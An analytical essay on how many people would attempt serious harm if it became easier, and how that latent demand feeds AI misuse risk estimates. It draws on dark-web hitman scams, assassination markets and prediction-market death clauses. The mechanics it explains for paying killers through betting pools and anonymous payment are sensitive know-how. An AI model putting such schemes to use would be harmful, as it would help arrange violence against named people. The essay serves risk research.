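# How many people would do serious harm if it became easier: the evidence and its use in AI risk estimates

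## What is latent demand for harm, and why do AI risk estimates depend on it?

Latent demand for harm is the additional harm that people would attempt if it required less money, skill, effort or risk. Transport planners use the same idea for roads. When a city widens a busy road, the new lanes often fill up within a few years. Some of the extra cars come from other streets, but others are making trips that people used to skip because the drive was too slow. A planner who counted only the cars on the old road would have missed those trips.

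Estimates of AI misuse have the same problem. An AI model that can coach a beginner through a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure makes some harms easier to attempt. How much extra harm follows depends partly on how good the coaching is, which AI developers can test, and partly on how many people would use it, which is much harder to test. Risk assessment normally means identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), testing what a model can do covers only the first step and part of the second.

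### A demand curve for harm

An ordinary demand curve shows how much of a good people buy at each price. For harm, the quantity is the number of serious attempts a year, and the price is the cost of harm, meaning everything an attacker must spend or risk, including money, time, skill, nerve and the chance of getting caught. Money is often the smallest part. A kitchen knife is cheap, and prison, fear or revulsion is more likely than its price to hold back a person angry enough to use one.

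The economist Gary Becker treated crime in this way. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings a gain Y, the punishment is f and the probability of conviction is p, the expected utility is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

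where U turns income into utility. Y includes "psychic" income, so the offender need not be after money. A higher p or f lowers the expected utility, and fewer people offend. Punishment works as a price that only the convicted pay.

In Becker's model, the offender always gets the gain, but a person who tries something difficult may fail. Suppose someone values success at B, an attempt has a total cost of C, and the chance of success is s. The attempt is worth making when s × B is greater than C, or equivalently when B is greater than C/s. The threshold is therefore C/s, the cost per expected success, which a tool can lower by reducing C or raising s.

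In an example from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), someone who thinks a bioweapon would take a year to build, with a 1% chance of success, seems less likely to try than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. The work per expected success is 1,200 months in the first case and 15 in the second, an 80-fold difference.

Latent demand consists of the people whose B lies between the old threshold and the new, lower one. Most people place a negative value on killing strangers, so they would not attempt it however easy it became. The size of latent demand depends on how many people are just below the present threshold, and that number cannot be derived from theory alone. People also act on their beliefs about C and s, which may be badly wrong, so a tool that only looks helpful could increase attempts without increasing successes.

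The elasticity of attempts is the percentage rise in attempts for each one per cent fall in the difficulty of doing harm, where difficulty includes time, money and the risk of punishment. For road traffic, reviews of the research estimate that a one per cent fall in travel time increases traffic by about 0.5 per cent in the short run and 1 per cent in the long run. For crime, Becker cited early work on seven felonies in US states, which found that a one per cent change in the probability of conviction or in the punishment generally changed the number of offences by less than one per cent. That work covered common crimes and fairly modest changes in one part of the difficulty, so a tenfold fall in the difficulty of a rare and demanding attack is far outside its range.

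If the elasticity stays constant, a tenfold fall in cost leaves attempts unchanged at an elasticity of 0 and multiplies them by about three at 0.5 and by ten at 1. But the elasticity may well vary, and attempts could barely change until the cost drops below some threshold and then jump.

### The formula, and the two places where a tool can act

The expected harm from misuse is a product of four terms:

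Expected harm per year = people in the group × attempt rate × chance of success × damage per success, summed over groups

The attempt rate is the number of serious attempts per million people per year in a given group. The formula sums over groups because a trained virologist and an accountant differ in what they could do, and perhaps also in how likely they are to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same structure for nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, which gives the same total of attempts.

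Suppose a group of ten million people has an attempt rate of 0.1 per million people a year, or one attempt a year in total. These attempts are hundreds of times rarer than US homicides, which Righetti puts at 50 to 80 per million people a year. Now suppose a new tool raises an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 10%.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
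| No tool | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| The tool helps only those who would try anyway | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| The tool also triples the number of attempts | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |

Without the tool, the group would succeed about once a century. With it, the group would succeed about once a decade if it made the same number of attempts, and about once every three years if it made three times as many. At 1,000 deaths per success, expected deaths would rise from 10 a year to 100 or 300.

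Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using a tool such as an AI model. In the table, uplift multiplies the harm by ten and the extra attempts multiply it by only three. But of the 0.29 successes a year that the tool adds, 0.2 come from the two newcomers and 0.09 from the person who would have tried anyway. An analyst who held attempts fixed would report about a third of the increase.

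The newcomers may succeed less often, because people who start trying only when something becomes easy are probably less determined than those who tried when it was hard. If they succeed 2% of the time instead of 10%, the total is 0.14, not much above the figure for fixed attempts. The total therefore depends on how capable and determined the newcomers are, as well as how many there are.

Published work differs on whether to let the number of attempts vary. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so in its model an AI assistant changes only the chance of success. Murray and colleagues let both change, and they separate "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. When they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one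 type of attack, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than about probabilities. Part of that gap arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no upper limit. Still, much of the uncertainty in such an estimate comes from quantities that capability tests do not measure.

### Why a harm is rare

Some harms are capability-limited, meaning they are rare because the people who want to do them can't. Many people would take the money from a bank vault, for example, but very few can get through the door. If a cheap device could open vaults, many more would be emptied. Other harms are intent-limited: few of the people who could do them want to. On any morning at a busy station, hundreds of people could push a stranger off the platform and almost nobody does, so a device that made pushing easier would change very little.

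The distinction between lacking the skill to do harm and lacking the desire determines whether a new capability matters. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A good tutor weakens the constraint if people lack skill, but makes little difference if hardly anyone wants to do harm.

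The same harm can be intent-limited in one group and capability-limited in another. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This suggests that something other than ignorance holds trained biologists back. How reassuring that is depends on the denominator, the number of people who had the chance to act. Twenty-five years of graduates at nearly 10,000 a year come to about 250,000 people. At the attempt rate in the worked example, 0.1 per million people a year, they would make one attempt in forty years. The rarity of attacks by biologists is therefore compatible with a rate that would be alarming in a group of ten million or more. Biologists are also an unusual group, with years of training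 and a career to lose.

A count of cases can also be misleading because of displacement, a switch from one method or target to another that leaves the total harm the same. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may try the house next door. Similarly, if poisoning gets easier, a murderer may use poison instead of a gun, which adds a poisoning without adding a murder. Becker allowed for this, noting that the number of offences of one type depends partly on the punishments for competing ones. Latent demand is what remains after subtracting the people who switched. But if the new method kills more people each time, the switch is not pure displacement, because damage per success has gone up even though the number of attempts has not.

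### Three kinds of harm

Demand for harm is almost certainly several quantities rather than one. Someone who wants a particular person dead, such as a spouse, a rival or a witness, has a motive that ends with that death. Fear of getting caught may be a large part of what deters them, so a method that promised distance or anonymity could matter a great deal. Someone who attacks a crowd does not much care which individuals die, and may expect to die or go to prison anyway. The threat of punishment may therefore already be a weak deterrent, and the remaining obstacles are mostly the preparation and nerve an attack requires.

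Wanting to cause mass death without limit is distinct from wanting to cause other serious harm. A person who releases a contagious pathogen cannot choose the victims or stop the spread. Righetti notes that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and that an infection may reach the attacker's own side. A lone actor, who plans and carries out an attack without an organisation's help, may worry less about this. Almost all the experts Righetti consulted thought the wish to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare.

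This limits what we can learn from any one body of evidence. Estimating an attempt rate requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate the rate of a new kind of event. People who try to hire a killer are a doubtful reference class for people who would start a pandemic. Both the attempt rate and the elasticity may differ between the three kinds by orders of magnitude, and not necessarily in the same direction.

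### Two views, and why crime statistics do not settle them

People disagree about how many would act if mass harm became easier. One view is that many would, and that difficulty is most of what stops them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries in an essay quoted by Transformer that AI could lend intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that "there are potentially a large number of such people out there". GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, holds that capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has. The other view is that hardly anyone wants to cause mass harm. David Manheim, a researcher interviewed in the Transformer article, said that most people don't want to do terrorism: "They're busy." Steph Batalis of Georgetown University added that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use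 a bioweapon.

The two views are closer than they sound, because "many" and "few" don't specify a rate. Suppose a tool has a billion users and one in a hundred million of them would make a serious attempt in a given year. That is few people by ordinary standards, but it means ten attempts a year. At a rate a hundred times lower, there would be one attempt a decade. The disagreement is over where in that range, or outside it, the true rate lies.

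Ordinary crime statistics cannot show how many people would do serious harm if it became easier. Police records and terrorism databases count what people attempted given how hard it was at the time. That gives one point on the demand curve, which is not enough to tell whether the curve is steep or flat. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and says this makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. The count would be low whether nobody wanted to carry out such an attack or thousands wanted to but could not.

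The one point is also uncertain. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, warn of selection effects in any record of behaviour that people try to hide. Righetti found only about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year. Their figure is a judgement rather than a count, but if it is even roughly right, the public record misses more than nine cases in ten.

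Better records would establish how many people do serious harm at its current level of difficulty, but not how that number would change if harm became easier. Evidence of that change has to come from situations where harm did become easier, or where someone believed it had, such as when a website appears to offer murder for hire.

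## What do fake hitman websites show about people who try to buy a killing?

Besa Mafia was a scam website that took money for murders but had no hitmen. By early 2016 it was open on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only through software such as Tor, which hides its users' identities and locations. Customers sent the names, addresses and photographs of people they wanted dead, and some also sent bitcoin. Outsiders obtained the messages, which are a rare record of people who believed that a killing had become easier to buy and tried to buy one.

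The killings weren't cheap. The usual fee was $5,000 to $20,000, while earlier research cited in *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) put the average price of a contract killing arranged in person at roughly $11,000 to $18,000. But the site seemed to spare buyers the difficulty of finding a killer, meeting him and trusting him not to talk. One advertisement in Roddy and Holt's sample read, "No risky meet-ups are required."

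### How the scam worked

The administrator, who called himself Yura, claimed to have professional hitmen across the United States, Canada and Europe. He said most were drug dealers who killed for extra cash. Customers registered, submitted the target's details, agreed on a price and paid in bitcoin.

Yura reassured nervous customers by pointing to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Dark-web drug markets use it to stop dealers from taking payment and sending nothing. Chris Monteiro, the researcher who exposed the site, explained to Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, in March 2025 that escrow protects a buyer from a dishonest hitman but not from a dishonest website. Yura also ran the "independent" escrow services to which he sent customers.

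After a customer paid, Yura always made an excuse and asked for more money. The hitman had got lost, or the police had stopped him, or the target needed a better and more expensive killer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Feds* (2020) describes one order, based on court filings. John Musbach, a computer technician in New Jersey, was facing charges for trading explicit photos with a teenage boy. According to prosecutors, he asked whether 14 was too young for a target and paid $20,000. Yura then told him that the hitman had been caught with cocaine and asked for another $5,000, which Musbach scrambled to find. Finally, Yura admitted that the site was a scam and demanded $20,000 more to keep Musbach's name secret.

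The operation later traded as Camorra Hitman and the #1 Hitman Marketplace. In 2022, at the request of the United States, Romanian police arrested five men they believed were behind it. The site shut down for a while and then came back.

### How outsiders came to read the orders

Monteiro works in IT in London and used to spend his evenings debunking dark-web legends. He wrote that Besa Mafia was fake. Yura cared a great deal about the site's reputation, so he first argued with Monteiro, then tried to bribe him, and then had someone send him a video of a burning car.

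Monteiro registered on the site as "Boaty McBoatface" and ordered a hit on Bob the Builder, the children's television character. He noticed that the web address of his order ended in a message number. When he changed the number by one, he could read another customer's messages. He then used a short script to copy the rest. Some messages were pranks or spam, but in others people discussed alibis, timings and payment, with real names and addresses included.

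Monteiro took a list of the most serious cases to Britain's National Crime Agency. The agency seemed pleased with it, but soon afterwards its officers broke down his door and arrested him on suspicion of running the site. Yura had been paying for blog posts that said Monteiro ran it. Monteiro handed over his material and was released.

In 2020 Monteiro found a way into the administrator's own page, where he could see new orders and payments almost as they came in. He shared them with Carl Miller, a journalist, and a small podcast team. London's Metropolitan Police found no British cases among the orders and sent the material to Interpol. This left the team unable to contact the officers who would handle each case, so they tried to warn the targets directly. Miller telephoned one or two dozen people, and nearly all of them took him for a scammer. Sending local journalists to people's homes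 worked much better, and police forces also responded better when the target came along. Monteiro lost his access in 2023.

### From accounts to convictions

The records can be used to estimate roughly how many people continue from each stage to the next, but they come from two different periods, and nobody has published the number of visitors, which is the first stage. In 2016 a hacker other than Monteiro posted part of Besa Mafia's database online. SiliconANGLE's *Hacker leaks data from darknet hitman website* reports 250 user accounts, 38 orders and more than 2,000 messages. The later figures come from Monteiro and the podcast team.

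| Stage | 2016 leak | Monteiro and the podcast team |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | unknown | unknown |
| Accounts | 250 | unknown |
| Orders or named targets | 38 orders | over 900 people |
| Orders passed to police | unknown | 175 |
| Arrests | unknown | 34 |
| Convictions | unknown | 28 |

The leak contained one order for every six or seven accounts. This is only a rough conversion rate, because some accounts belonged to would-be hitmen, pranksters and at least one researcher. The leak may also be incomplete. *Besa Mafia* (Dissent, 2016), a post on a blog about data breaches, quotes someone claiming to be a site administrator as saying that only a third of the database had leaked. If so, the full database would have held about 750 accounts and 115 orders. But this person also insisted that the hitmen were real, and had good reason to make the business look busy.

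Most people who wrote in only inquired. The journalist Eileen Ormsby, who read the leaked messages, reports in *The Little Texas Hit that Wasn’t* that only a few customers paid tens of thousands of dollars.

The larger totals are also imprecise. Vice reported "thousands" of orders in its coverage of the Romanian arrests, while Rhysider says the list has a little over 900 people. The larger figure probably includes enquiries, repeat orders and junk, so 900 is the better count of real people named as targets.

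It is less clear how many of those orders were paid for. People often use 175 as the number of paid orders, and Miller's *The Criminal Internet* describes the list as people whose deaths "had been ordered and paid for". But Vice's *How I Accidentally Ended Up in a Secret Battle*, a 2024 article by the podcast's producer, says only that the team gave 175 orders to the police. *Kill List* (Miller and Monteiro, 2025), the description of a conference talk, mentions bitcoin payments "in some cases".

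Romanian prosecutors put the losses at about €500,000. At the usual fee of $5,000 to $20,000, that would cover only 25 to 100 customers paying full price, well short of 175. Either the prosecutors missed some of the money, which is quite possible with bitcoin, or many of the 175 paid only a deposit or nothing. It seems safest to treat 175 as the number of orders serious enough to report, and as a likely upper limit on how many were paid.

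Published counts of arrests differ mostly because they come from different years. In August 2020 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least eight people charged worldwide. By the time of the Romanian raids in 2022, Monteiro estimated that police had arrested around 25 paying customers since 2020. The 2024 article gives 34 arrests and 28 convictions. Miller and Monteiro's talk in August 2025 gives the same numbers and adds that the sentences total over 180 years, or more than six years per conviction. Because neither number had changed in a year, the 2025 figures appear to repeat the podcast's final tally. They cover only cases that came through the team, and police in the United States, Switzerland and Austria have arrested other customers since Monteiro lost access, so the true total is probably higher.

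Arrests are a poor measure of how many buyers were serious. If a country's police ignored a tip about an order, the buyer was missing from the arrest figures, no matter how much they had paid.

### Who the buyers and targets were

The buyers nearly always wanted a particular person they knew killed or hurt. Many of the targets were women whose husbands or former partners had placed the order. When the podcast team told a woman in Switzerland that someone had paid to have her murdered, she said she wasn't really surprised, because she was going through an ugly divorce. Other targets included a man in Wisconsin who was fighting over custody and suspected his ex-wife, and a woman in France whose ex-boyfriend wanted revenge.

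Women placed orders too. *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2023) reports that Kristy Felkins sent Besa Mafia 12 bitcoin, then worth about $5,000, to have her ex-husband killed, and corresponded with the site's administrator from February to May 2016. OCCRP's *Italian Police Arrest Man who Hired Hitman on the Dark Web* describes an Illinois woman who paid another fake site, the Sicilian Hitmen International Network, $12,000 to kill the wife of a man she was having an affair with.

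A minority of motives had nothing to do with love or marriage. Business partners ordered hits on colleagues. One man wanted a customer service worker killed for refusing to refund money he had lost on a betting site.

The largest payment Monteiro and Miller saw, more than $50,000, was for a kidnapping rather than a murder. Ron Ilg, a doctor for newborns in Spokane, Washington, wanted his estranged wife kidnapped and drugged until she dropped the divorce, and he offered bonuses for each step. FBI agents found his username and password for the site on a sticky note in his safe. He was sentenced to about eight years in prison.

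These buyers seem much like people who hire killers offline. Roddy and Holt cite earlier work showing that most contract murders in the United States involve amateur killers, commonly hired to kill a spouse or partner. No buyer in the published cases resembles someone who wants to kill many strangers, so the buyers are a reasonable reference class for targeted murder but a poor one for mass attacks.

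### What buyers did when nobody died

In 2016, Stephen Allwine, a church deacon in Minnesota, used the name "dogdaygod" to pay Besa Mafia about $12,000 to kill his wife, Amy. The FBI learned of the order and warned her at the couple's home while Allwine was in the room, but didn't know he had placed it. After no hitman came, he bought scopolamine, a severely disorienting drug, from a dark-web seller who did deliver. He gave his wife a large dose, shot her and arranged the scene to look like suicide. Investigators found traces of cleaned-up blood and later traced the Besa Mafia payment to his bitcoin wallet. He is serving life without parole.

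Allwine is an example of displacement. He preferred to have a stranger kill his wife, but killed her himself when the stranger failed to appear. Others at least looked for a substitute. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Debunking Online Hitmen* describes Yue Zhou, who paid a site in bitcoin, found out it was a scam and then asked a neighbour to do the killing. One of the Texans in Ormsby's messages refused to pay Yura in advance and wrote that he had "a local alternative".

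If most buyers were like Allwine, the websites would be weak evidence of latent demand, because those buyers would have killed even without a working service. So it matters how many buyers tried to kill by other means after the service failed.

Nobody has systematically tracked what the buyers did next. In 2020 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported only one such killing, Amy Allwine's. Prosecutors did not accuse Musbach of trying again after Yura cheated him. Vice's report on the Romanian arrests says that "some" people on the list were killed by whoever placed the order. Monteiro told Rhysider that probably dozens of people on the list are dead and that he could have saved half of them.

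If "dozens" means 24 to 36 deaths, and buyers caused half of them, then buyers killed 12 to 18 people, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the 900 named targets. If all of those victims were named in the 175 more serious orders, the share would be 7 to 10 per cent. But some of the deaths Monteiro reports may be coincidences. At an ordinary death rate for adults in early middle age, about 0.25 per cent a year, around nine of the 900 would die within four years anyway. He mentions one young man who died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound two weeks after somebody paid $5,000 to have him killed. Monteiro could not tell whether there was foul play.

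Even on the high figure, nine in ten of the serious buyers did not go on to kill their target, so most murders by a real hitman service would not have happened otherwise. These buyers would pay thousands of dollars for a death, but most would not kill the target themselves, at least not within the next few years. They seem to have been paying in large part for distance from the killing.

There are reasons to think follow-through would have been higher if the sites had never existed. Yura kept customers waiting for weeks or months, and rage may cool in that time. By the end, many had lost their savings and feared blackmail. Police arrested some of them, and warnings put some targets on their guard. A buyer who had never found the site might have spent those weeks looking for a local killer or a weapon. The low rate of follow-through is therefore a fairly good sign that most of the demand was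 additional, but it doesn't show exactly how much.

### Other sellers, and a joke that people believed

Besa Mafia had competitors. Between August 2018 and September 2019, Roddy and Holt collected 24 websites that openly advertised contract violence, 20 on the dark web and four on the ordinary web. They found the sites by searching for phrases such as "hitman assassin service pay btc" and by checking a well-known directory. They saved every page and coded the text and pictures by hand.

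The advertisements included details meant to make them believable. Eleven mentioned a military background, seven claimed ties to the mafia or a life of crime, and nine offered escrow. Eighteen required payment in advance, but only three described any circumstances in which the customer could get a refund. Among the sites that listed a price for a basic killing, the average was about $23,300 and the median was $12,500, so a few very high prices pulled the average up.

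Roddy and Holt suggested that the high prices might include a premium for anonymity, which they thought ran against press reports that all such advertisements were fake. They also noted that in other illegal markets, sellers who charge far above the going rate are often fraudsters who target newcomers. Fraud is the better explanation. Studying advertisements can show how sellers try to win trust, but not whether any of them ever killed anybody. Rhysider, who looked into the question for his episode, found that every hitman site on the internet was fake, with scammers running most and police running the rest. His further claim that hitmen in general are pretty much a myth is too strong, because the research Roddy and Holt draw on includes real contract killings in Britain, Australia and the United States, though those killers don't seem to advertise on websites.

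RentAHitman.com shows how little it takes to attract a customer. Bob Innes, a Californian, registered the name in 2005 for an IT business, using "rent" to mean "hire us" and "hit" to mean web traffic. The business was unsuccessful, but when he opened the site's mailbox a few years later, he found hundreds of messages, several of them asking for murders. In 2010 a woman named Helen wrote from Canada wanting three relatives dead. Innes passed her emails to the police, who arrested her, and he has since kept the site running as a trap.

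The site is an obvious joke. A banner links to the FBI's page for reporting internet crime, and a privacy notice cites the "Hitman Information Privacy and Protection Act of 1964". People still fill in the order form. CBS News' *Novato Man's Parody Website Nets Nefarious Contract-Killer Clients* reports that the site gets a couple of requests a week, and that one came from a self-described 14-year-old in Alaska who wanted his whole family killed.

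Innes waits about a day before replying, then asks whether the person still wants the service and would like to speak to a "field operative". He refers people to the police only if they say yes. Wendy Wein, who wanted her ex-husband dead, said yes in 2020 and pleaded guilty in 2021. Many of the messages are hoaxes, and about 10% have led to legitimate investigations, according to *How Bay Area man's 'Rent-a-Hitman' site is leading to arrests* (Kreutz, 2021).

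A couple of requests a week is about 100 a year, so if a tenth are serious, that makes around ten serious cases a year. Innes's claim that he prevented 150 murders is harder to believe. A tenth of "hundreds" of messages would be a few dozen cases at most, so he may be counting intended victims rather than requests. Nobody can know how many of them would have died.

The one-in-ten figure is still useful because it shows how far a raw count of enquiries can overstate intent. The form was on the open web and free to fill in, and nine in ten messages led to no investigation. Sending $5,000 to a stranger is a much stricter test of intent, so an estimate of serious demand should start from payments where possible.

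### Turning the orders into a rate

Calculating an attempt rate requires a yearly count and a number of people to divide it by. The podcast team began work in June 2020 and continued for three or four years (accounts differ), so the 175 orders come to about 50 a year and the 34 arrests to about 10. The full list of 900 names built up over roughly seven years, from 2016 to 2023, or about 130 a year.

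The denominator is harder to choose. It could be the number of Tor users, since the site could only be reached through Tor. Tor has roughly two to three million users on a typical day, and the table below uses 2.5 million. The denominator could instead be all adults in the United States and western Europe, where most of the known cases arose. There are about 600 million of them.

| What counts as an attempt | Per year | Per million Tor users | Per million adults |
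|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 10 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Orders passed to police | 50 | 20 | 0.08 |
| All named targets | 130 | 52 | 0.2 |

For the orders passed to police, the rate is 20 per million a year with one denominator and 0.08 with the other, a 240-fold difference. The highest figure in the table is about 3,000 times the lowest, even though all the figures describe the same website.

The Tor column is the more misleading of the two, though neither is simply wrong. It assumes that buyers already used Tor, but the operators drew in people who were searching for a hitman on the ordinary web and then sent them to the dark-web site. Someone who installed Tor to order a murder came from the general adult population, not from existing Tor users. More people also use Tor at some point in a year than on a given day, and counting them all might bring the 20 down to 5 or lower.

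The adult column gives the rate at which people in the general population placed a serious order with this one operator, at these prices, when few had heard of the site or believed in it. The rate is 0.08 per million, hundreds of times lower than the US homicide rate. To estimate latent demand, we would want to divide the number of people who placed serious orders by the number of adults who knew of the site and thought it was genuine, but nobody has measured the second number.

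The share of would-be customers who believed in the site could be small. Those who paid were unusually credulous. They overlooked stock photographs and bad spelling and sent thousands of dollars in bitcoin to a self-declared criminal. The Texan who got Yura to lower the deposit from $5,000 to $500 still wouldn't pay, pointing out that a real gang would hardly worry about a customer refusing to pay afterwards. He wanted his wife dead at least as much as some of those who paid, but he appears in the records as an enquiry. Others will have read one of Monteiro's articles and never contacted the site. If only one in a hundred of the people who would have used a genuine service believed in this one, the underlying rate would be about 8 per million adults a year, between a tenth and a sixth of the US homicide rate. The one in a hundred is only an illustration, but estimating real demand from the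 number of scam victims requires a figure of this kind.

Other biases inflate the count. Yura paid freelancers to write blogs, reviews and Reddit posts saying that the site was real, and he was a persistent salesman. When the Texan explained that a divorce court was watching his spending, Yura suggested that he buy casino chips and pretend somebody had stolen his wallet. Musbach needed no persuading, since he had been looking up poisons before he found the site. But someone who searched in anger one night might have gone no further without the glowing reviews and the friendly administrator. Some of the 50 orders a year therefore came from people whom the advertising helped to persuade. A real service would presumably advertise too, so these buyers belong in a forecast of its effects, but not in a count of people who were already looking for a killer.

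## Why did assassination markets fail, and does paid violence grow when a market works?

An assassination market is a betting pool on the date of a named person's death. Anyone can add money, and whoever predicts the date correctly collects it. Someone who plans to kill the target has the best chance of predicting the date, so the pool acts as a standing offer to pay for a killing. It pays out only after the target dies, which should suit buyers better than paying in advance, as Besa Mafia demanded.

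As far as is publicly known, nobody has bought a killing through an assassination market, and the few markets that opened attracted little money. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to pay for a killing, or perhaps the design doesn't work. However, criminal networks in Europe hire attackers online, and this has led to real attacks, so researchers can also study paid violence where sellers exist.

### How the bet was supposed to work

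The best-known version comes from Jim Bell, an American MIT graduate. His essay *Assassination Politics* (Bell, 1997) proposed using encryption and digital cash against government officials who, in his view, violated people's rights. People were already debating the essay on mailing lists in early 1996.

An organisation would publish a list of names and the sum pledged against each, and supporters would add to the sums anonymously. Anyone who hoped to collect would send in a name and date, encrypted so that the organisation could not read them, along with a payment to discourage wild guesses. If the target died, the predictor would send the decryption key. The organisation would check the date and release the prize as digital cash that only the predictor could unlock. It would never learn who the winner was, or whether the winner had done anything except guess. Bell claimed that this made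 the scheme legal, according to a 1997 report on the mailing list Politech.

Bell also estimated demand. If one American in a thousand would pay a dollar to see an official dead, he calculated, the bounty would be about $250,000. The arithmetic is right, but he assumed the figure of one in a thousand.

### Where the scheme breaks

The killer has to trust whoever holds the money, because he commits the murder first and can hardly complain to anyone if the organiser then keeps the pool. A record of past payments would reassure him, but the first killer has no record to check.

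A correct date is also weak proof that the winner caused the death. The winner might have guessed, or might be a nurse looking after a dying politician. A killer whose plan slips by a day loses the prize unless he has paid for several guesses. Because the organiser needs reliable news of the death, the scheme works best for famous targets, who are more likely to have bodyguards.

Contributors have a different problem, which economists call free-riding. Suppose 10,000 people would each give $100 to see a hated official dead, for a total of $1 million. Each of them gets the result whether or not they contribute, and $100 makes a pool of $75,000 only about 0.1 per cent larger. Most would do better to let others pay, so a pool can stay small even when many people want the death. A small pool attracts no killer, and until one appears, contributors have little reason to add more.

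The final obstacle is the police. Anonymous payment hides the money but does nothing about witnesses, cameras or bodyguards, and the organisers are an obvious target. In a mailing-list exchange in January 1996, someone asked Bell what would stop the authorities from assassinating the people who ran such an organisation. Bell (1996), in *re: Assassination Politics*, answered, "Technically, 'nothing.'" He still thought the technology made something like his scheme close to inevitable. Bell attracted official attention without running anything. In February 1997, US tax agents seized his 1986 Honda for back taxes and found a printout of the essay inside. He told Politech's reporter that they had overreacted and had given his idea publicity he could never have bought.

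### What people pledged in 2013 and 2018

In 2013, someone using the name Kuwabatake Sanjuro opened a site called Assassination Market, which took contributions in bitcoin. As in Bell's scheme, whoever correctly predicted the date of a target's death would receive the funds, according to Euronews' *Bitcoin assassination market targets include Bernanke and Obama* (2013). OCCRP's *“Dark Web” Site Aims to Finance Assassinations* reports that a would-be killer had to embed the date in a bitcoin donation beforehand, and that Sanjuro would keep one per cent.

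The site had six targets after four months. Forbes' *Meet ‘Assassination Market’ Creator Who’s Crowdfunding Murder With Bitcoins* put the largest bounty at 124.14 bitcoins, then worth nearly $75,000, for Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The bounty for President Barack Obama was 40 bitcoins, or about $24,000 at the same exchange rate, and the bounty for Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, was 10 bitcoins, or about $6,000. None of the other three bounties was larger than Bernanke's, so the total for all six must have been between about $105,000 and $330,000.

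These were poor terms for a killer. The bounty on Bernanke was four to seven times the usual price of a contract killing arranged in person, but he was one of the most prominent officials in the United States, and the killer would have had to trust whoever ran the anonymous website to pay.

The dollar figures also overstate what contributors gave up. Bitcoin traded at around $100 for much of the summer of 2013 and at about $600 when Forbes reported the bounties. Someone who contributed in the site's first weeks may have spent about a sixth of what their bitcoin was later worth. The number of contributors is also unclear. A single early bitcoin investor could have supplied the whole Bernanke bounty, perhaps as a protest against central banking and without expecting anyone to collect.

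Augur, a prediction market that launched in 2018, seemed to remove the need to trust someone to hold the money. Its software held the stakes and paid the winners, and it ran on Ethereum, a blockchain network that no single party controls. CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* explains how someone could use it to pay for a killing. The buyer creates a market on whether a person will die by a certain date and bets heavily on "no", and the killer bets on "yes".

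Suppose a "yes" contract costs 2 cents and pays $1 if the target dies by the end of the year. A killer who buys 20,000 contracts spends $400 and gains $19,600 if the target dies. That money comes from the people who bet on "no". If the target survives, they get their stakes back plus the killer's $400, so someone who wants the target dead can bet on "no" and lose money only if the target dies. But they can't reserve the bet for a killer. Any gambler can take the "yes" side, and the contract pays even if the target dies of natural causes.

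Vice found Augur bets on the deaths of Donald Trump, Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett and the actress Betty White, who was 96. Most pools on the platform had few or no bets, though the one on Trump had dozens of trades. Reason attributed the Trump bet to one person, who apparently placed it for fun after a discussion on Twitter, but others may have joined in later. Given White's age, a bet that she would die within months is not evidence that anyone wanted to kill her. The death contracts give little sign that anyone was seriously trying to buy a killing.

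Augur was also small, and most of its markets did badly, including the death contracts. CoinDesk reported nearly $1.5 million staked on more than 600 markets of all kinds, an average of about $2,500 each. By October, BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction Market Augur* (2018) treated the whole project as a disappointment.

### Death clauses on the large prediction markets

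Prediction markets no longer lack money. Trading on those registered with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), passed $25 billion in 2025. Most of the risk of accidentally creating an assassination market now comes from ordinary political questions. For example, a contract on whether a president will leave office this year pays out if the president resigns, and may also pay out if the president is murdered.

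Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known companies, have handled this differently. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, found that Kalshi's contract on Trump leaving office had a clause that would pay everyone the last traded price if he died, instead of resolving to "yes". Someone who bought "yes" cheaply and then killed him would gain little, unless the price rose before trading stopped. Kalshi had a similar clause for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, but not for Jerome Powell, its chair. Polymarket had no such clause for Trump, so his death would count as a "yes".

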